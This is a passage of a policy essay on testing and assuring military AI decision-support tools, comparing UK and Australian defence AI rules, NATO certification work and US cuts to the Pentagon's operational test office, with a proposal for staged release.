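The table could still make weak evidence look stronger than it is. For example, finding 27 of 30 planted faults is compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 73%. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), which reports discussions about certifying industrial machinery, notes that different auditors should ideally reach the same verdict on the same case, but that objective criteria for accepting one are hard to devise. A supplier may also want to withhold some of its evidence to protect trade secrets. Agreeing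 on the defeating conditions in writing before the tests begin would help, because failures would then be harder to explain away.

### What the official rules require

Someone independent has to judge such a case, and national rules differ in how clearly they provide for this. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) covers all the department's AI, from research to retirement. At every stage, one named Accountable Officer must document and accept the system's risks, limitations and controls, and pass this information to the next officer. Britain's rules cover testing in more detail.

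| | UK | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Planning tools | Named as within scope | Covered with all other AI |
| Operating conditions | Teams must define them and test at their edges | AI must work reliably in "well-defined use cases" |
| Updates | Teams must test old and new behaviour | Ongoing assurance, with no specific rule on retesting |
| Unacceptable behaviour | Withdrawal until review | Provisions for the risk of failure |
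| Number of trials or pass mark | None | None |

Neither government could sensibly set the same pass mark for a leave-booking program and a tool that chooses where a brigade attacks. But if there is no set standard, a team in a hurry can decide that 20 trials are enough. It would be better to make each team publish the failure rate it will accept and the number of trials it will run within the ministry before testing starts, so that others could object.

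The two countries also differ on opacity. Australia requires the relationship between an AI system's inputs and outputs to be "traceable", which would exclude most language models if officials read it literally. The UK Ministry of Defence accepts that an individual output may be impossible to explain, and relies on testing to establish the overall risk. The British position is more realistic, but it depends more on the quality of the tests.

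JSP 936 is partly aspirational. Its cover note calls it an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools were still in development. AI Knowledge Tree's *Supporting Resources* lists the second part, which contains the detailed risk-assessment guidance, as unavailable to the general public. According to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*, each major organisation in the ministry has appointed a senior officer for responsible AI. These appointments establish who should answer for the testing, but not whether anyone has done it.

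NATO's guidance is at an earlier stage. The British directive reported in November 2024 that the alliance's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI. A common standard would help a multinational headquarters, where a British officer may have to rely on a tool that another country tested. The standard would need to describe the test conditions, because the officer couldn't learn from a certificate alone whether the tests included woodland, for example.

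Australia requires personnel to seek early legal advice on AI in a weapon system, to find out whether it needs an Article 36 legal review. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want such reviews to be mandatory for decision-support systems, which would cover tools that are not part of any weapon. But a lawyer can find that a tool is capable of lawful use without knowing how often it mistakes tractors for launchers. Testers should therefore measure that error rate before the legal review, and the approval should lapse if the rate changes.

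The main US directive on autonomous weapons does not cover decision-support systems. Rosen and Anderson-Samways report that a team established under the 2026 defence authorisation act will develop a standard framework for assessing AI models, and they urge the Pentagon to fund more testing before the framework is ready. But the Pentagon has reduced its own capacity to oversee tests. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered large cuts to the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress.

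| Authorised civilian posts at DOT&E | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All areas | 89 | 30 | 45 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |

The office also cut its list of programmes under oversight from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, and GAO found several causes for the reduction. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that by February 2026 the list included only 15 of roughly 110 active programmes on a fast-track route for new equipment. These figures cover all kinds of weapons, and the armed services have their own test organisations, so the figures don't show how many headquarters tools have gone untested. They do suggest that an independent expert is less likely to examine such a tool.

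Hegseth justified the cuts by finding that the office held back "our ability to rapidly and effectively deploy the best systems to the warfighter", as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. He has a point about delay, because soldiers could spend a year without a reliable fuel checker while they wait for it. GAO also found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, but it left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle and without the expertise to oversee some programmes. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports the auditors' warning that troops could receive equipment with "undocumented shortfalls". In August 2026, a letter to Hegseth published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026) complained that the department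 still hadn't provided any analysis to justify the cuts.

An army can shorten the wait without giving up the tests by releasing a tool in stages. The river tool's fuel and bridge checks could go to brigades once they had passed a few thousand automatic trials, while its ranking of sites ran alongside staffs working without it for another year. People who understand both land warfare and machine learning would still have to decide when the ranking was ready, and in January 2026 DOT&E had five civilian posts for all of land warfare.
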